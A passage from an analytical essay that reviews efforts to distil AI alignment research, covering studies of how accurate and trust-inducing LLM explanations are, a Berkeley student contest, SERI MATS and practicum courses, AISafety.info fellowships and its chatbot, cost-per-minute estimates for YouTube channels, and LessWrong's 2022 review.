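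Chan and colleagues found a further weakness in what models add. They scored claims that simplified the source separately from claims that explained it with outside information. When GPT-5.2 wrote for a general reader, its simplifications scored 0.98 for faithfulness to the source, but its added explanations scored only 0.64 for factual accuracy. When it was given a profile of the reader, the scores were 0.95 and 0.51. The accuracy measure is harsh, because it checked each claim against just five excerpts from the medical literature, so a true claim could fail for lack of a matching excerpt. Even so, much of a distiller's job is adding material such as new examples, which readers can't check against the original.

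Explanations from models can also make readers trust a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the explanations users rated most helpful were those a model had produced separately from the reasoning behind its answer. Those explanations did not make users correspondingly better at judging whether the answer was right.

None of these studies used alignment research, so they are only a rough guide to how well a model would explain it. But they change the case for human explainers, because a human explanation now has to improve on one that readers can get from a model for almost nothing. An article that takes 40 hours to write and saves each reader half an hour needs 80 readers to save as much time as it took. If a model's explanation would already have saved each of them 20 minutes, the article needs 240. If the model's version is subtly wrong, the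 article may be worth far more than the time it saves.

Independent distillers who mainly restate published papers have the most to lose from this. Those who check claims with the original researcher, find a new way to explain the subject or test drafts on readers have more left to do, and they can hand some of the writing to a model. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred abstracts that a person had written and a model had edited, while those written entirely by a person or entirely by a model got 27 or 28% each. The adjunct role is probably the safest, because much of what an adjunct distiller explains hasn't been written down, and someone has to question the researcher to learn it.

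## What the contests, courses and fellowships produced

Rice's criticism appeared on 25 May 2022, two days before the end of the contest that had helped prompt it. Courses and paid fellowships followed over the next year and a half. Together, the contest, courses and fellowships produced hundreds of explanations, but little evidence about whether alignment researchers found any of them useful.

### The Berkeley student contest

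Effective Altruism UC Berkeley, a student group, announced the contest that April in *Calling for Student Submissions*. Entrants had to choose a piece of alignment research, explain it more clearly than the original did, and add a new example or application. The organiser took inspiration from Wentworth's appeal but seems to have wanted recruits more than explanations. The announcement lists reaching computer science students who had never heard of alignment as its first aim, and "potentially" producing useful distillations as its last.

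The contest was open only to students. When someone asked about including independent researchers and self-taught people, the organiser declined because the purpose was to build up university groups. One commenter thought that even several explanations of the same text would be valuable, since writing them gets students thinking about alignment and shows which students are promising. By that standard, an explanation can succeed even if nobody needs it. The contest was therefore an odd test of Wentworth's proposal, especially as experienced technical writers couldn't enter and students who won had no job to move into.

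A commenter had warned early on that an amateur could easily write something that looked good but contained subtle misunderstandings only people in the field would catch. All five judges worked in alignment, which partly addressed this worry. Two judges scored each entry for depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. They also gave an overall rating out of ten, independent of the rubric, and could add as many points as they liked for an "X-factor" that the other categories missed. The announcement had also included a score for rigour, but the organiser's later list of criteria omits it.

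To allow for strict and lenient judges, the organiser divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. This works less well when each judge reads only about 19 entries, because a judge who happens to get a strong batch will have a high average, which lowers the adjusted score of every entry in it. The organiser then focused on the entries that both judges had rated above average. Each of these had two ranks, one for each score, and the entries with the lowest combined ranks won. An entry ranked third and eighth, for a total of 11, beat one ranked first and twelfth, for a total of 13.

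Of the 48 distinct entries, 19 scored above average with both judges. If the judges had scored at random, each putting about half the entries above average, the number would have been about 12, so they agreed to some extent about which entries were better. But the judges were experts, and nobody tested whether readers who had struggled with the original understood it after reading the entry.

The entries came from 26 universities, and the contest awarded 17 prizes totalling $9,000, or about $188 per entry: one of $2,500, one of $1,250, six of $500 and nine of $250. The total excludes the pay of two students who helped with advertising. The organiser and others spent an estimated 130 to 150 hours on the contest, about three per entry, not counting the time entrants spent writing. The organiser, who hadn't studied computer science, found the entries helpful and had heard the same from a couple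 of other people. Nobody seems to have counted the readers, so the hours the entries saved can't be estimated.

Adam Khoja of UC Berkeley won first prize for *Understanding Selection Theorems*, which explains Wentworth's programme for proving what kinds of agent a selection process, such as evolution or neural network training, tends to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with an explanation of a paper on small changes to images that make a classifier mislabel them. When the organiser asked for feedback, Wentworth said Khoja was at about the right level for SERI MATS. This suggests the contest could identify a promising trainee researcher, one of its aims. It is weaker evidence that Khoja's article would help someone who couldn't follow Wentworth's.

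Callum McDougall of Cambridge, who won one of the $500 prizes, came closest to making a career of explaining. Within months McDougall was helping to run a course on distillation, and later wrote much of the teaching material for ARENA, a programme that trains people in the engineering side of alignment research. The contest may have had little to do with this. Students who enter a contest about explaining alignment research are already interested in it, and the winners are probably among the most able, so some of them would probably have entered the field anyway. Comparing the winners with entrants who narrowly missed a prize would be more informative, though with only 17 winners it could detect only a large effect.

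The evidence of influence is better at Berkeley, where most of the five entries came from people who had never had contact with the student group. A couple of them later joined its reading groups or attended its socials. The organiser thought the contest would have been worth the time if it led a few people into AI safety careers.

### Distillation as a training exercise

SERI MATS participants were writing distillations before Wentworth published his call. Longterm Wiki's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* reproduces an announcement from 5 December 2021, when the programme was finishing a six-week trial. In the last phase, each participant distilled and expanded on an earlier piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post that Hubinger had picked. The organisers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these distillations within two weeks.

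This weakens the claim that Wentworth started the trend. LessWrong's topic page *Distillation & Pedagogy* is older still, and was last edited in August 2020. The Berkeley organiser credited Wentworth's post, so it led to at least one programme. But SERI MATS already had a reason to assign distillations, and a participant published one on another of Hubinger's ideas as late as July 2022.

Hubinger used the 2021 posts to decide who would go on to do original research with a mentor. The writers therefore had to convince an expert that they understood the material, which is different from helping a reader who doesn't. The arrangement also moved the best distillers straight into research. That makes sense for a programme meant to produce more researchers, but it is nearly the opposite of what Wentworth wanted for distillation.

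The Distillation for Alignment Practicum tried to teach explaining for its own sake. Its organisers began work around the time of Wentworth's post, and he later told them to rebuild the course from scratch. In August 2022 they published *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, which described a six-week trial to begin in mid-September. They wanted 9 to 20 participants, in three to five groups of three or four, each with a facilitator.

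Participants would spend the first week on what makes a distillation valuable and the second on how to write one, partly by studying what made certain well-known papers compelling. They would use this to form a hypothesis about what works. The third week would cover how to understand a difficult text, and participants would write their own distillation in the fourth and fifth. In the sixth, they would review how it had gone and revise their hypothesis. The organisers compared this process to the scientific method and admitted they weren't sure what makes a distillation great.

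That comes closer to Rice's idea of studying exposition than anything in the contest. But each participant would finish only one distillation, which is a weak test of any hypothesis about writing. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, an applicant said the syllabus was too theoretical at the start, and suggested writing something short in the first week, getting feedback and then refining it. They also described distillation as their "Plan B" if research engineering didn't work out.

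One commenter was also confused about what the course was teaching. They had thought distillation meant presenting ideas from one existing work, or one person, more clearly or concisely. But the curriculum's examples seemed to include any intuitive piece of writing that drew on many works, and the commenter couldn't see how that differed from doing conceptual research and writing it up well. One of the organisers replied that a distillation "takes existing research and reinterprets it in a new light", and distinguished two other kinds of work. "Bushwhacking" meant cutting a path through a confusing subject such as infra-Bayesianism, and "propagating" was more like what Rob Miles does. The distinction is useful because a piece that does one of these well may do the other badly. But the organiser's definition of distillation is broad enough to cover a lot of original research.

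The organisers do not seem to have published any results from the practicum, so it is unclear how many people finished it or whether their writing improved.

### AISafety.info

Rob Miles, Wentworth's example of an independent distiller, started AISafety.info, also known as Stampy, a project that paid people to work full-time on explanations. The site is an interactive set of questions and answers about the risks of advanced AI. Clicking on a question opens the answer and brings up related questions, so the site can cover a lot without making readers scroll through it all.

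Early in 2023 the project advertised its *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, which offered up to five people $2,500 a month to write and edit answers with Miles, full-time for three months. Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens funded it. Applicants had to start contributing to the site first, and the team judged them on their answers, their feedback to other writers and their ideas for improving the site. In effect, applicants were following Wentworth's advice to start writing and use the results to get funding.

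A second round ran from July to October 2023, with the same pay and at least five places. The project chose its fellows mainly through a three-day writing event in June, which also offered $2,200 in prizes. If each round had five full-time fellows, their pay totaled $75,000.

After the two rounds, in October 2023, the site had 280 live answers and hundreds of drafts. The pay works out at about $270 per live answer, although volunteers wrote some of those answers before the fellowships began, and the fellows also spent time improving old ones. This figure is not comparable with the $188 per entry in the Berkeley contest, because a contest entry might be a long explanation of one difficult theorem, while the site's answers summarise key ideas and link to fuller sources.

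The fellowships had a clear advantage over a contest because they had somewhere to publish the results. When asked whether two other AI safety writing contests had inspired the scheme, a project member said no. Those contests had no clear outlet for what people wrote, the member said, whereas AISafety.info had spent three years building one and Miles could send large numbers of people to it. Before the October launch, a project member estimated that the site's various addresses drew about 20,000 unique visitors a month in total. Another described traffic at the time as "pretty low".

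Most of those visitors were probably not alignment researchers. The site is meant for everyone from complete newcomers to people looking for a way into the field, so its answers help more with learning the basics than with following new results. The fellowships were also temporary, and the project promoted them partly as a way for aspiring researchers to get started.

The site also has a chatbot. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it searches a curated collection of articles and posts for passages relevant to a question, has a language model summarise them, and shows the summary with links to the sources. The summary can still contain fabricated claims, so readers have to check it. Someone who watched about two months of recorded sessions wrote in *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* that most early use came from developers.

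By 2026 Stampy's AI Safety Info was short of money. Its donation appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, begins "Stampy is about to die". A skeleton crew was spending $6,000 a month, half the usual amount, and hoped to finish an improved chatbot and a video with Miles. The appeal asked for $40,000, enough for three or four months, and had raised $395 as of May 2026. More articles came last on the team's list of uses for the money, after short videos, translations and outreach events.

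### Why viewing figures are a poor measure

*Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all* was a funding request for AISafety.info. In a discussion of it, a member of the project suggested that text can cover more subjects than Miles's YouTube channel, link to more resources and suit people who would rather read. But the attention videos get is easier to measure, and two people have tried to estimate what it costs.

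Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, borrowed the approach of GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. They estimated the minutes people had spent watching each channel and weighted them for the importance of the audience, how well the message came across, and how far they themselves agreed with it. Then they divided by cost. For Miles they assumed costs of about $100,000 a year over ten years, based on roughly $300,000 in grants over three. Assuming viewers watched a third of each video, they got 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 per dollar before weighting. They calculated that a dollar spent promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about eight minutes.

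The weights matter a great deal. Miles's audience got a weight of 12, while the audience of Rational Animations, another channel about AI, got 4. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them thought of Miles first. Three people also said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch had met most of the 50 at gatherings in San Francisco, where people already interested in the subject are easy to find. Another YouTuber objected that Miles comes to mind first because he was the earliest. The same YouTuber said the estimate of viewing time for their own short videos was too low by a factor of ten.

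Even with better data, Abramovitch and Chen's metric would not measure distillation. A distillation helps a researcher largely by taking less time than the original, but they count every extra minute of viewing as a benefit. A ten-minute video that replaces an hour spent on a difficult paper saves the viewer 50 minutes but adds only ten to the channel's total. A 20-minute video that explained the paper no better would add twice as much if people watched to the end.

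Abramovitch and Chen compared ways of communicating about AI safety in general, and time spent watching is a reasonable first measure for that. Commenters pointed out that it doesn't show whether viewers understood anything or acted differently afterwards. The three people who credited Miles with their careers are better evidence of an effect, but bringing people into a field is different from helping those already in it understand each other.

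### The annual review

In LessWrong's annual review of older posts, one user assessed what had followed *Call For Distillers* when posts from 2022 were up for review. The reviewer was apparently Raemon, who had also made that last edit to the site's page on distillation. They thought some of the results were great but many were "kinda meh", and by then they felt a slight aversion on seeing "distillation" in a title. They weren't sure how much Wentworth's post had caused, because the community had seemed ready for a wave of such projects anyway.

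The reviewer's explanation was that good distillation takes a lot of skill, while many people were writing distillations to learn. This is a reasonable way to study, and the reviewer had sometimes recommended it, but when beginners publish their exercises, good explanations become harder to find. Olah and Carter count that kind of noise as a form of research debt, so many weak distillations can add to the problem distillers are trying to solve. The hours-saved test misses this harm because it counts only the people an explanation helps, not those who open it, find it no clearer than the original and give up.

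The reviewer didn't blame Wentworth for this, as he had listed the skills a distiller needs and recommended investing in them. He had called for people who specialise in distillation, and contests and training exercises don't automatically produce them. The review was one reader's impression, not a systematic assessment, but it agrees with Rice's prediction of mediocre output. It also fits how the programmes worked. Berkeley paid for single pieces, and SERI MATS used distillation to select researchers. AISafety.info did pay people to explain full-time, but offered each of them only three months.

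*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranks Wentworth's post 110th of the 161 posts that finished with a positive score. Only 168 of the 5,330 posts published on LessWrong in 2022 reached the final vote. Voters rated how good or important they thought the post was, so its rank is weak evidence about the programmes that followed.

Some posts that explained existing ideas ranked higher than "Call For Distillers". *Introduction to abstract entropy* came 30th. *Six (and a half) intuitions for KL divergence*, about a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, came 60th. Its author, Callum McDougall, had won $500 in the Berkeley contest that spring.
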